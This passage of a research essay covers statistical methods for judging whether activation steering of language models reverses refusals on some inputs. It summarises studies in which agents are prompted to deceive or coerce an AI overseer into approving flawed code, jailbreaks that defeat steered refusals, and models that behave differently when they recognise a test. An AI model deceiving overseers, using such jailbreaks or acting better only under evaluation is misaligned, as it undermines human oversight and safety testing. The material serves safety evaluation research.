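In the first example, 10,000 conversations would include about 3,000 compliers and 2,000 defiers. Instead of a ratio of −0.30, the developer would find effects of about 0.10 for compliers and 0.30 for defiers, with standard errors of no more than about 2 points. This method assumes neither monotonicity nor any of its weaker substitutes. It requires one extra reply per conversation, and it works only if the intermediate behaviour happens early enough to generate both versions. Pairing is much harder when an agent expresses a false belief after an hour of work.

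When replies are sampled, a defier pair may arise by chance. The comparison within each type is still fair, because the random choice comes after both replies exist.

### Other routes from steering to the outcome

Every method that uses the ratio relies on the *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that steering affects Y only through D. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (Ding and Lu, 2016) defines it as requiring that always-takers and never-takers, the two groups whose intermediate behaviour never changes, have the same outcome with and without the intervention. The assumption is plausible in a double-blind drug trial, where nobody knows who received the drug. Random assignment does not guarantee it, and *Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework* (Bowden, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2020) stresses that whether it holds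 depends on which intermediate variable the analyst picks.

Steering probably violates this assumption, because the vector changes the computation behind every token, not just the decision to refuse. When a steered model still answers a harmful request, its answer may be shorter, vaguer or full of warnings, and each of these could affect whether the user gets usable instructions. When the model would refuse with or without steering, the steered refusal may be firmer. Ong and colleagues found side effects on many behaviours besides the intended one, and even unrelated vectors can change what a model does.

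Even small effects through other routes matter, because the ratio divides them by c − d, the rise in refusals. If steering raises safe endings by 2 points through other routes and raises refusals by only 10 points, the ratio is too high by 0.02 / 0.10, or 20 points. A stronger vector would raise refusals more and so magnify these effects less, but it would probably have more side effects too.

The developer can test the restriction by generating both replies in advance. If both replies are refusals, or neither is, the choice between them should not affect how the conversation ends. A clear difference in endings within either group shows that something other than the refusal matters. The developer can also switch steering off after the first reply, so that the vector affects the rest of the conversation only through that reply's text, though the text may still differ in ways other than refusing.

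### A worked case with AI agents

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the ratio to evaluate AI agents in *Inter-Agent Influence*, with a prompt as the instrument instead of a vector. One language model, the agent, sought approval from another, the overseer, for something the overseer should reject, such as code with a known security flaw. In some runs, a prompt told the agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the overseer. D is whether the agent attempted the tactic, and Y is whether the overseer approved. An attempt at deception means making a false claim, and an attempt at coercion means stating a threat. Each tactic's analysis pooled more than 21,000 transcripts from three kinds of review.

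| Tactic | Attempts without the prompt | Rise in attempts (points) | Rise in approvals (points) | Ratio (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 5.2% | 93.1 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| Deception | 3.5% | 75.3 | 31.4 | 41.7 |
| Coercion | 0% | 61.6 | 5.9 | 9.5 |

The ratio uses every run, whereas a simpler analysis kept only prompted runs in which the agent attempted the assigned tactic and followed the other rules. The simpler analysis gave 13.1 points for coercion, but it is unreliable because only a fifth of the coercion runs passed the filter, and they were not a random sample.

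A defier here is a run in which the agent would attempt the tactic without the prompt but not with it. Smith and colleagues use the rate of attempts without the prompt as an upper bound on the share of defiers. They caution that this bound may be too low, because most runs without the prompt ended at the overseer's first reply, so the agent had less time to try anything. For persuasion, the prompted runs provide a tighter bound that avoids this problem, because a defier makes no attempt when prompted and only 153 of the prompted runs, less than 2%, contained no attempt.

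So defiers can bias the estimate only slightly in this study. For deception, d/(c − d) is at most about 0.035 / 0.753, or 0.046. Even if the effect of lying differed by 50 points between compliers and defiers, the estimate would shift by only 2.3 points under Noack's formula.

The exclusion restriction is a much bigger problem. Overseers approved more often in prompted runs even when the agent attempted no deception (by 18 points) or no coercion (by 6 points). One likely reason is that prompted runs continued after a rejection, which gave the overseer more chances to change its decision. Another is that some agents made claims about how the code would be deployed that the case files could neither confirm nor contradict, and the study did not count these as false.

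Smith and colleagues estimate that removing the excess would lower the ratio to about 36 points for deception and 6 for coercion, if the extra turns help equally with and without an attempt. The correction for deception may be too small. About 21% of prompted runs had no false claim, and subtracting 18 points for those runs alone gives (0.314 − 0.21 × 0.18) / 0.753, or about 37 points, close to the published 36. If the other routes also added 18 points in the runs with a false claim, the lies would account for only (0.314 − 0.18) / 0.753, or about 18 points.

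Four of the deception estimates for single pairs of models exceed 100 points, which is impossible for an effect on an approval rate. Three of these are within sampling error of 100, but the fourth is 116 points with a standard error of 6, which is strong evidence that an assumption fails for that pair.

The choice of D also affects the estimate. When the study counted a deception attempt only if the agent later admitted the false claim, the ratio rose from 41.7 to 48.0 points, because the same rise in approvals was divided by a smaller rise in attempts. Claude models almost never made threats, so the ratio for coercion could not be computed for any of the six pairs in which they were the attacker. The same difficulties would arise with a steering vector, which would probably have more side effects than a prompt that names the desired behaviour.

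### When steering makes some answers unusable

Sometimes the intermediate behaviour determines whether there is an outcome to measure. A program can score a multiple-choice reply only if it contains a readable answer, and a model's stated confidence exists only if the model states one. Statisticians call this *truncation by death*, after trials where health can be measured only in patients who survive. Ding and Lu follow Rubin in arguing that the effect on such an outcome makes sense only for patients who would survive under either treatment. The exclusion restriction doesn't help here, because using it would mean assuming that the effect on this group is zero.

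For steering, the corresponding group is the always-valid inputs, which have a valid answer both with and without steering. Suppose 95% of answers are valid without steering and 80% with it. If steering never repairs an invalid answer, every input with a valid steered answer also has a valid unsteered one, so 80% of inputs are always valid. This assumption is monotonicity again, with validity as the behaviour and steering only able to reduce it. Without this assumption, steering could repair any of the 5% of answers that are invalid without it, so the always-valid share is between 75% and 80%.

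Comparing only the valid answers can mislead. Suppose the model picks a risky option in 60% of its valid unsteered answers and 70% of its valid steered ones, an apparent increase of 10 points. Out of every 100 inputs, 95 give valid unsteered answers, 57 of them risky, but steering makes the answers to 15 of those 95 inputs invalid. The other 80 inputs, the always-valid group, have 42 risky unsteered answers (52.5%) if the unsteered answers to those 15 were all risky, and 57 (71.25%) if none were. The steered rate for the same 80 inputs is 70%, so the true effect on this group is between −1.25 and +17.5 points.

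These are called *trimming bounds*, because the calculation trims the most or least risky answers from the larger group until the two groups are the same size. For a score on a scale, the developer would cut the top 15/95 of valid unsteered scores for one bound and the bottom 15/95 for the other. If steering can also make invalid answers valid, the developer has to trim both groups. With 75 always-valid inputs, the bounds widen to −8 and +25.3 points.

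Magnusson, Schmidli and colleagues (2018) address a related problem in *Bayesian inference for a principal stratum estimand to assess the treatment effect*. Using a trial of siponimod, a drug for multiple sclerosis, they wanted to estimate its effect on disability among patients who would not relapse with or without it. The drug also prevented relapses, so the relapse-free patients in the two arms were not comparable. Their bounds on the effect are narrow when few patients avoid relapse only because of the drug. They also put the assumption that the drug never causes a relapse into the prior of a Bayesian model, so an analyst can loosen it gradually and see how the estimate changes.

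A developer who can run each input both with and without steering doesn't need these estimates. Under greedy decoding, the inputs with valid answers in both runs are the always-valid group, and comparing those answers gives the effect directly. The developer still needs to count separately the inputs where steering made the answer invalid. If the developer scores those answers as "behaviour absent", every such input that showed the behaviour without steering will be counted as a defier, even though the model may not have changed its choice.

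### Broken answers in a gambling task

Walsh and Barkett (2026) ran into this problem in *Representation Without Control*. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper than after one they have settled, and Walsh and Barkett tested whether a language model does the same. They built a vector in the usual way from 756 matched pairs of prompts, each pairing a settled outcome with an unsettled one. They then used it to steer Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 648 prompts. Each prompt asked for two whole numbers: a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5.

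Steering at a strength of −50 disturbed the reply format, and 222 of the 648 replies, about a third, did not contain exactly two whole numbers. Claude Sonnet, Grok and GPT-5.4 had written 216 prompts each, and the failures affected 106 of Sonnet's, 70 of Grok's and 46 of GPT-5.4's, so an analysis of valid replies alone would give too little weight to Sonnet's prompts.

Walsh and Barkett compared each steered reply with the unsteered reply to the same prompt, which restricts the comparison to the always-valid group. Between 473 and 483 pairs were usable at each steering strength. The number hardly changed between strengths of 50 and 150, so many of the missing prompts may have failed without steering too. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, but the median change was zero at every strength, and steering in the opposite direction did not reverse the effect. Walsh and Barkett concluded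 that the vector does not reliably control risk-taking.

The definition of a valid answer affected the result. At −50, a program could extract numbers from 478 pairs, but only 426 steered replies had exactly two numbers, so at least 52 of those pairs included a malformed reply. Requiring exactly two numbers cut the average change from 11.8 francs to 7.2. The usable prompts can also differ between strengths, so a change in the average may partly reflect a change in the prompts. Keeping only the prompts that are valid at every strength would remove that problem but leave a smaller group. Up to half of the wagers could have fallen even with a median of zero, and the paired replies would show how many did.

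## From a test sample to every possible input

Paired runs show which of the tested inputs are defiers, but the claim that a vector has no defiers also covers untested inputs. Suppose one steering vector has no defiers, and a second has the same effect on every prompt except one, which it turns from refused to answered. A random test will almost certainly miss that prompt and find no defiers for either vector, so it can't show which vector has none. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) make the same point about experiments that replace a model's internal activations, noting that functions can agree on finitely many tested states and differ arbitrarily elsewhere.

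### What a clean test means for a billion requests

A random sample can only support a claim about a rate. Excluding a defier rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes 2,995,731 clean inputs, or about six million replies, by the zero-defier formula for paired tests. If a service then receives a billion requests of the same kind, steering could still reverse up to about 1,000 of them. After a clean test of only 1,000 inputs, it could reverse up to about three million. Lowering that limit to one request would take about three billion clean inputs.

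These figures apply only to the kind of request the developer sampled. If the developer tested harmful requests, and one in a thousand of the billion requests is harmful, a rate of one in a million means about one reversal.

Large companies face the same limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model before releasing it. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations and does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a test of one million has only about a 10% chance of finding it.

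When replies are sampled, a model can also fail only rarely on a given input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them, but with 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. If steering raised the chance of a harmful reply to a request from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, that request would be an input-level defier. Yet 50 runs with steering and 50 without would produce no harmful replies about 95% of the time.

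### Oversampling suspected groups

A developer who suspects where the defiers are can test more inputs of that kind and then correct for the oversampling. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, automated this for school mathematics problems with about 100,000 versions of each template. Their program ran a batch of versions, shifted its sampling towards the names and numbers that had produced wrong answers, and repeated this ten times. It then weighted each failure by P/Q to estimate the true failure rate, where P is the version's original probability of selection and Q is its new one.

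Failures were often concentrated. In one template, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The number of runs needed fell by a factor of 156 in the best case, but by no more than about 17 for any other combination of model and template, and by less than three for many. The reduction is small when failures are spread out.

Suppose role-plays make up 1% of harmful requests, and 2% of role-plays are defiers. If no other requests are defiers, the overall rate is 0.02%. If the developer tests 3,000 role-plays and 3,000 other requests, about 60 will be defiers, and multiplying their share of the role-plays by 1% estimates the overall rate. A random sample of 6,000 harmful requests would contain about one defier on average, and 30% of the time it would contain none.

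Oversampling helps measure defiers that exist, but it weakens the claim if all 6,000 inputs are clean. Each group then has an upper limit of about 0.12%, using 97.5% confidence for each so that both limits hold together at 95%. The upper limit for the weighted total is also 0.12%, compared with 0.05% for a clean random sample of 6,000, because only half of the tests covered the other 99% of requests.

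Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to replies. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sample from the copy, and estimate the original model's rate on a request as

(1/k) Σ [p(reply) / q(reply)] × h(reply)

where k is the number of replies, p and q are the reply's probabilities under the original model and the unsafe copy, and h is 1 if a judge calls the reply harmful. A harmful reply that the copy gives 1,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a reply. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500. A developer could run it on both the steered and the unsteered model to look for very small falls in the chance of refusal, provided the model's weights are available.

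A precise estimate for one wording may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times, without trying to get past the safeguards of the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the rewordings.

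### Searching for a counterexample

A developer can search for a defier instead of sampling inputs. If m is the score from the multiple-choice experiments, an input is a defier under greedy decoding when the smaller of m(unsteered) and −m(steered) is above zero. An optimiser can change the prompt token by token to raise that number. If the number rises above zero and two runs confirm the reversal, the developer has disproved monotonicity, even if the prompt looks strange.

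If the optimiser finds no defier, the developer has learned much less than if it had found one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that an optimiser may search the wrong kind of input or stop at a solution that is only locally best. They also warn that it may find a behaviour too rare to matter in practice. That is a problem only for a claim about rates, because a single defier disproves the claim that there are none, even if it is a nonsense string that no user would type.

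A successful search also doesn't show how common defiers are, because the optimiser deliberately left the ordinary distribution of prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that moves towards failures in steps and keeps track of their probability:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(failure given the last level)

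If a tenth of the inputs at each level reach the next, six steps are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a million. Each step needs only enough runs to estimate a probability of about 10%. For steering, the levels could be defined by how close the steered model comes to answering a request that the unsteered model refuses.

Eshra and colleagues tested the method on overlong and repetitive replies, in some cases with as few as 200 runs. But they generated their prompts from random numbers and a small model's token vectors, and they say that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. The method also needs near misses to find failures, so it could miss a defier that depends on one particular phrase if similar prompts don't come close to failing.

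### Extrapolating to rarer inputs

Jones and colleagues forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. For each request, they measure the probability p that the model produces a harmful output, which can be tiny but still above zero. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and let S be the share of requests that score above ψ. For the highest scores, extreme value theory suggests a straight line:

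log S = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. Along that line, each time the share of requests becomes ten times smaller, −log p is multiplied by the same factor.

A developer could try this with p₀ − p₁, the fall in the chance of refusal under steering, in place of p. Suppose the fall is at least 0.01 points for one in 100 requests and at least 0.1 points for one in 1,000. The factor is then 0.75, and the line gives these forecasts.

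| Share of requests | Fall in the chance of refusal (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | at least 0.01 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | at least 0.1 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | at least 0.6 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | at least 2.1 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | at least 5.4 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. In their main experiments, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

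They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they assumed that deployed requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Going from 1,000 tested inputs to a billion would mean extrapolating across six orders of magnitude. A rare feature that reverses steering but is absent from the test would not lie on the line.

A developer can use the method to forecast defiers but not to rule them out. If no tested input shows a fall, there is no data to fit a line to. If ten do, the fitted line gives every larger fall some positive probability, so the forecast rate never reaches zero.

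### Formal certificates

A formal certificate is a proof about every point in a region. To rule out defiers, a developer could prove that the steered model's refusal score stays above zero throughout the region, since an input that the steered model refuses can't be a defier. Failing that, it would be enough to prove that steering never lowers the score there. The region is usually a small neighbourhood around the token vectors of one prompt.

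In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified a simpler property, whether an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token. They tested GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million). On GPT-2 Medium, they certified 41% of cases, although a search for counterexamples had found none in 91%, and each input took about 45 minutes. For deeper layers, the usual version of the method estimates the error from samples and enlarges it by a safety factor, because the fully proved bound is much looser.

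The neighbourhoods were also tiny. At the main settings, their radius was 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest change of token, so each contained only one real prompt. Certifying a neighbourhood would not show what happens if a user changes a single word. Llama-3.3-70B, which several of the steering experiments used, has about 200 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium.

Larger regions of inputs are harder to check. Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that finding the exact worst case for even one attention head is NP-hard when all the token vectors can vary within boxes, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. The problem becomes tractable if the developer lists the allowed token substitutions in advance, which is also closer to how real prompts differ. Ataei's approximate certificates, tested on every head of GPT-2 Small, were typically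 4 to 20 times tighter than those from a standard method. But a result for one head doesn't determine what the whole model will write.

Another approach is to prove that a small part of a network, called a circuit, can stand in for the whole. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full model's output throughout a set of neighbourhoods. Suppose a developer had such circuits for both the steered and the unsteered model. If the steered circuit's refusal score were at least 2δ higher than the unsteered circuit's everywhere in those neighbourhoods, steering could not lower the full model's refusal score there.

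A failed certificate does not mean that a defier exists, because the bound may simply be too loose.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses "certified" in a statistical sense. The method is for experiments that change a model's internals and report an average score. It requires the researcher to state a distribution D of inputs, a distribution Π of interventions, and a score Y between 0 and 1. The method then gives a confidence interval for the average score,

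θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I from Π

Stopping when the results look good invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, so Asiaee uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance of all containing θ. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, giving smaller shares to larger sample sizes.

A more efficient version treats the test as a series of bets. For each candidate value m of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against m. After each result, the capital is multiplied by

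1 + λ(Y − m)

where λ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before the result is known. If m is the true average, the gambler can't expect to make money and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method therefore rules out any m for which the capital reaches 20.

Asiaee also lets the researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. The researcher draws a share α of the interventions from a suspect list and the rest from Π, then weights each score by its intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the mixture. The weights cancel the oversampling on average and never exceed 1/(1 − α). The inputs must still be independent draws from D.

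The first experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Asiaee cut one of its layers from 512 units to 256 and tested whether the reduced network still gave the same answers as the original when some activations in both were swapped with those from another image. With a tenth of the kept units swapped, the best reduced network agreed with the original about 99% of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify at least 90% agreement, compared with 1,141 for the simple method. With half of the units swapped, agreement fell to 69%, so the certificate depends heavily on the choice of Π.

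In the second experiment, GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "John gave a drink to" with the right name. Asiaee corrupted the prompts and restored the activations of 13 attention heads from the original runs. This recovered 97% of the original score difference on average, and the betting method certified a recovery of at least 95% after 357 tests.

Adaptive sampling, which is guided by past failures, was less successful. When agreement was only just above 90%, adaptive sampling needed 3,800 tests to certify it, while ordinary random sampling needed 1,217. Adaptive sampling was better suited to showing that agreement was below 70%, but it still needed 118 tests, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling. These figures are medians of five runs, so the smaller difference may be due to chance.

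The method certifies θ, which is an average, so a mean recovery of 97% could include complete failure on 3% of prompts. The recovery score also sets negative values to zero, so reversals, where restoring the heads made things worse, count the same as prompts on which it did nothing.

To count wrong-way pairs instead, a developer would let Π contain only the steering vector in question, at one layer and strength, and set Y to 1 for a wrong-way pair and 0 otherwise. Under greedy decoding, θ is then the share of defiers in D. Asiaee's rule limits λ to between −0.5 and 0.5, so each clean pair can multiply the capital by at most 1 + m/2. Reaching 20 takes about 6/m clean pairs, compared with 3/m for a test of fixed size, so being able to stop at any time about doubles the number of inputs needed. Excluding a rate of 0.3% takes roughly 2,000 clean inputs, and excluding a rate of one in a million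 takes roughly six million. The simple version would need about 1.8 million inputs to exclude 0.3%.

For sampled single-token answers, Y could be the fall p₀ − p₁, or zero if the probability rises, as in the lower Fréchet bound with one group per input. Neither score makes the result a proof about every input.

### Refusing if either version refuses

A developer can get a guarantee for every input by changing the system instead of testing it further. The service runs each request with and without steering and refuses if either version refuses. Its outcome is

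Y = max(Y(0), Y(1))

which can't be less than Y(0). The combined system therefore has no defiers relative to the unsteered model, even on prompts that an attacker designs. The proof does not depend on how the vector works.

Vector B in the earlier example had 35 compliers and 15 defiers. Applying this rule to it gives 95 refusals out of 100, and nobody has to identify the defiers in advance.

The guarantee also holds for sampled replies. The chance that at least one version refuses is p₀ plus the chance that only the steered one does, so it is at least p₀ however the developer chooses the random numbers. If steering lowers the chance of refusal from 0.6 to 0.5, running each version once, independently, gives a chance of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8, that at least one refuses. But running the unsteered model twice would give 0.84, so a developer should check that any improvement comes from steering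 and not from the second run.

Running the model both with and without steering roughly doubles the computation. The service can save some of it by running the unsteered model first and skipping the steered run if the first reply is a refusal, but most ordinary requests would still need both runs. Users also wait longer because the service can't show any text until it has checked the replies.

The rule also needs a judge to recognise refusals. Suppose the service sends the steered reply if the judge labels only that reply a refusal, and otherwise sends the unsteered reply. The service can then replace a refusal with an answer only if the judge labels the unsteered refusal an answer and the steered answer a refusal. If each error has a 2% chance and the two are independent, this would happen for 0.04% of defiers, but an unusual request could cause both errors at once.

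For refusals, the service can remove this risk by sending a fixed refusal message if the judge finds a refusal in either reply, and the unsteered reply otherwise. The user then gets a refusal whenever the unsteered model refuses, even if the judge makes a mistake. The judge's mistakes can still cause unnecessary refusals or lose the benefit of steering. This method doesn't work for behaviours such as giving honest feedback, which have no standard message.

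The combined system also refuses harmless requests more often. If the unsteered model refuses 2% of them and the steered model 5%, the combined system refuses between 5% and 7%. It keeps every refusal the unsteered model makes, including unnecessary ones that steering would have removed.

The guarantee covers one reply to a given text, not the whole conversation, because an extra refusal may change what the user tries next.

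### Steering only when a detector fires

An option that takes less compute is to steer only when a detector flags a request as harmful. When the detector doesn't fire, the user gets the unsteered reply, so the request can't be a defier. This protects most harmless requests from the side effects of steering. But a good detector fires on almost all harmful requests, including those that the unsteered model would refuse and the steered model would answer. To remove these defiers, the detector would have to recognise when the unsteered model would answer, which we could otherwise learn by running that model first.

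The two methods can also be combined. The service runs the steered version only when the detector fires, and then refuses if either version refuses. In an invented comparison using vector B, the detector fires on 80% of harmful requests of each type and 10% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 harmless requests, 20 are refused without steering, 50 with it, and 60 in at least one of the two conditions.

| | Refused out of 100 harmful | Defiers among them | Refused out of 1,000 harmless | Runs per request |
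|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Always steer | 80 | 15 | 50 | 1 |
| Steer when the detector fires | 76 | 12 | 23 | 1 |
| Refuse if either version refuses | 95 | 0 | 60 | 2 |
| Refuse if either does, when the detector fires | 88 | 0 | 24 | 1, or 2 if it fires |

The last option keeps the guarantee at a much lower cost, but gives up 7 of the 35 extra refusals. The guarantee doesn't depend on an accurate detector, because an attacker who evades the detector gets the unsteered model's reply and is no better off than without steering.

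## Applying the tests to safety-critical steering

Developers steer refusal to make chatbots safer, or to stop them turning away harmless requests. They also steer models during safety tests, to keep them from behaving better because they recognise the test. In either use, a single input on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect can matter a great deal. A developer can usually say which direction of change in refusal is wrong for a given request, but this is much harder to judge in a safety test, because the right result depends on what the model would do outside the test.

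### Refusal has two right directions

Developers want a model to refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, so someone has to label each request as harmful or harmless before the test. The target behaviour is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. A defier is then a harmful request that goes from refused to answered, or a harmless one that goes from answered to refused. If the target behaviour were refusal for every request, a vector that made the model refuse everything would have no defiers.

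Harmful and harmless requests need separate defier counts. If a vector raised the refusal score equally on every request, there would be no defiers among harmful requests, but every harmless request whose outcome changed would be a defier. Subtracting the vector would reverse this. Steering can help both groups only if it raises the refusal score on harmful requests and lowers it on harmless ones, which requires the model to represent the two differently.

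In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four open chat models, with two to eight billion parameters, to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They compared five steering methods, each designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests, for instance by including such refusals among the examples to imitate. They then tested the models on harmful requests, both plain and combined with jailbreaks, texts written to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreak test had 2,500 prompts, and another model judged whether the replies were safe.

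The table gives their results for the usual steering vector, which is a difference between two averages. The ranges for the share of defiers are Fréchet bounds calculated from the published rates. They ignore sampling error and assume that each safety score is the share of replies that were safe.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies, plain harmful | Defiers | Safe replies, jailbreaks | Defiers |
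|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 4–7% | 55% → 27% | 28–55% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 2–14% | 60% → 44% | 16–56% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 8–13% | 92% → 77% | 15–23% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 0–4% | 60% → 44% | 16–56% |

Changes in safety on plain harmful requests were mostly small, and Gemma improved. On jailbreaks, safety fell by 5 to 30 points for all 20 combinations of model and method. A developer who tested only plain requests could have released the Gemma vector as an improvement on both counts. Because the steered and unsteered models received the same prompts, comparing the two stored replies to each prompt would narrow the wide ranges without any new runs.

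Goyal and Daumé examined the activations to find the cause. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that pushed harmless requests towards an answer also pushed the jailbroken ones towards an answer. This fits the argument about directions, although the evidence comes from a two-dimensional projection of one layer's activations. They suggest including jailbreaks in the examples used to build vectors, but warn that this may not protect against new attacks.

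### Vectors for other traits also change refusals

A developer who steers a trait unrelated to refusal may not think to test refusals. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, built vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness and applied them to six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often harmful requests got an unsafe reply, with and without two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised that rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

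Without a jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 percentage points. But in one case, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised the rate of unsafe replies to plain requests from 4% to 42%. If the target behaviour is a safe reply, between 38% and 42% of those requests were defiers.

Much of the difference between vectors came from their angle to the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. Vectors made the model safer when they pointed along this direction and less safe when they pointed against it. Under one of the jailbreaks, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, but the smallest model had no clear relationship. In the Qwen models, a vector that pointed along the refusal direction also made the model refuse many more harmless requests, while one that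 pointed against it reduced those refusals.

Checking the angle between a steering vector and the refusal direction takes almost no computation, so it is a good first screen, but it can't replace a count of defiers. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average change in unsafe replies shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers restore the removed part. The correlation also describes whole vectors, not single requests, and like Tan and colleagues' slopes, it leaves out the unsteered model.

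Other ways of changing behaviour have side effects too. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. Their side effects included jailbreak success and refusals of harmless requests. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects, and no activation-steering method beat a well-written prompt on the intended effect without causing worse side effects. These results are again averages, but they suggest that a developer should put a prompt through the same paired test before choosing a vector.

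### Steering a model that recognises the test

*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become more likely to recognise evaluations during training, and steered against the components involved. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic system card, apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.6. In that card, steering with one vector against evaluation awareness raised the model's rate of misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not that of Sonnet 4.5. Other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects.

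An auditor who steers in this way wants the test result to match what the model would do in deployment, regardless of whether that makes misbehaviour more or less common. The higher rate therefore isn't necessarily the true one, and whether a change goes the wrong way depends on an outcome that nobody has observed.

| Change in the test when steered | If the model would misbehave in deployment | If it would behave well in deployment |
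|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour → misbehaviour | Steering corrected the test | Steering spoiled the test |
| Misbehaviour → good behaviour | Steering spoiled the test | Steering corrected the test |

In a hypothetical test of 200 scenarios, a model misbehaves in 10 when unsteered and 24 when steered, because steering adds 16 cases and removes 2. A paired test finds all 18 changes, but anywhere from none to all of them could be defiers in the sense that matters here. Repeating the runs would not narrow that range. The auditor could report that the model misbehaved in at least one condition in 26 scenarios. This count includes every case the unsteered test found, but it may also include behaviour that the vector created.

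One solution is to practise on a model whose deployment behaviour is known. Hua and colleagues did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026). They trained a model on documents saying that it writes type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. The documents also said that a certain cue always means a test. Further training rewarded type hints in evaluation settings. The resulting model wrote them more often in tests, and steering made it act as if deployed even when the cue was present.

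Here the correct direction of the effect is known, since steering should make the model write fewer type hints. The team built the vector from the model before its extra training, so the vector could not simply encode the new habit. This is good evidence that steering can undo a learned response to being tested. It is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour. Type hints are harmless and nothing else would make a model leave them out, whereas a vector could also make blackmail more common by weakening the model's refusals.

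Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, trained a classifier to recognise passages in which a model reasons about being tested, and edited the model's weights along the direction the classifier found. Editing weights is a different way of steering, but a paired test works the same way. They then gave three models 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript. One task in each pair named a real institution and the other an invented one. A task counted as carried out if the model filled in the tool call, so no judge was needed. The table shows how often the models carried out the tasks that named real institutions.

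| Model | Unsteered | Awareness suppressed | Awareness amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Suppressing evaluation awareness made Qwen3 carry out twice as many harmful tasks, while the other two models carried out fewer. The suppression worked equally well in all three by the usual check, because on a sample of another benchmark none of them still mentioned being evaluated.

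Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that Qwen3 had been holding back because it recognised a test. If so, amplifying the recognition should have made it more cautious, but the rate at which it carried out the tasks rose slightly, from 20.1% to 22.2%. The edit may instead have weakened refusals directly. The paired outcomes show only that at least 21.7% of the tasks went from refused to carried out, which fits either explanation.

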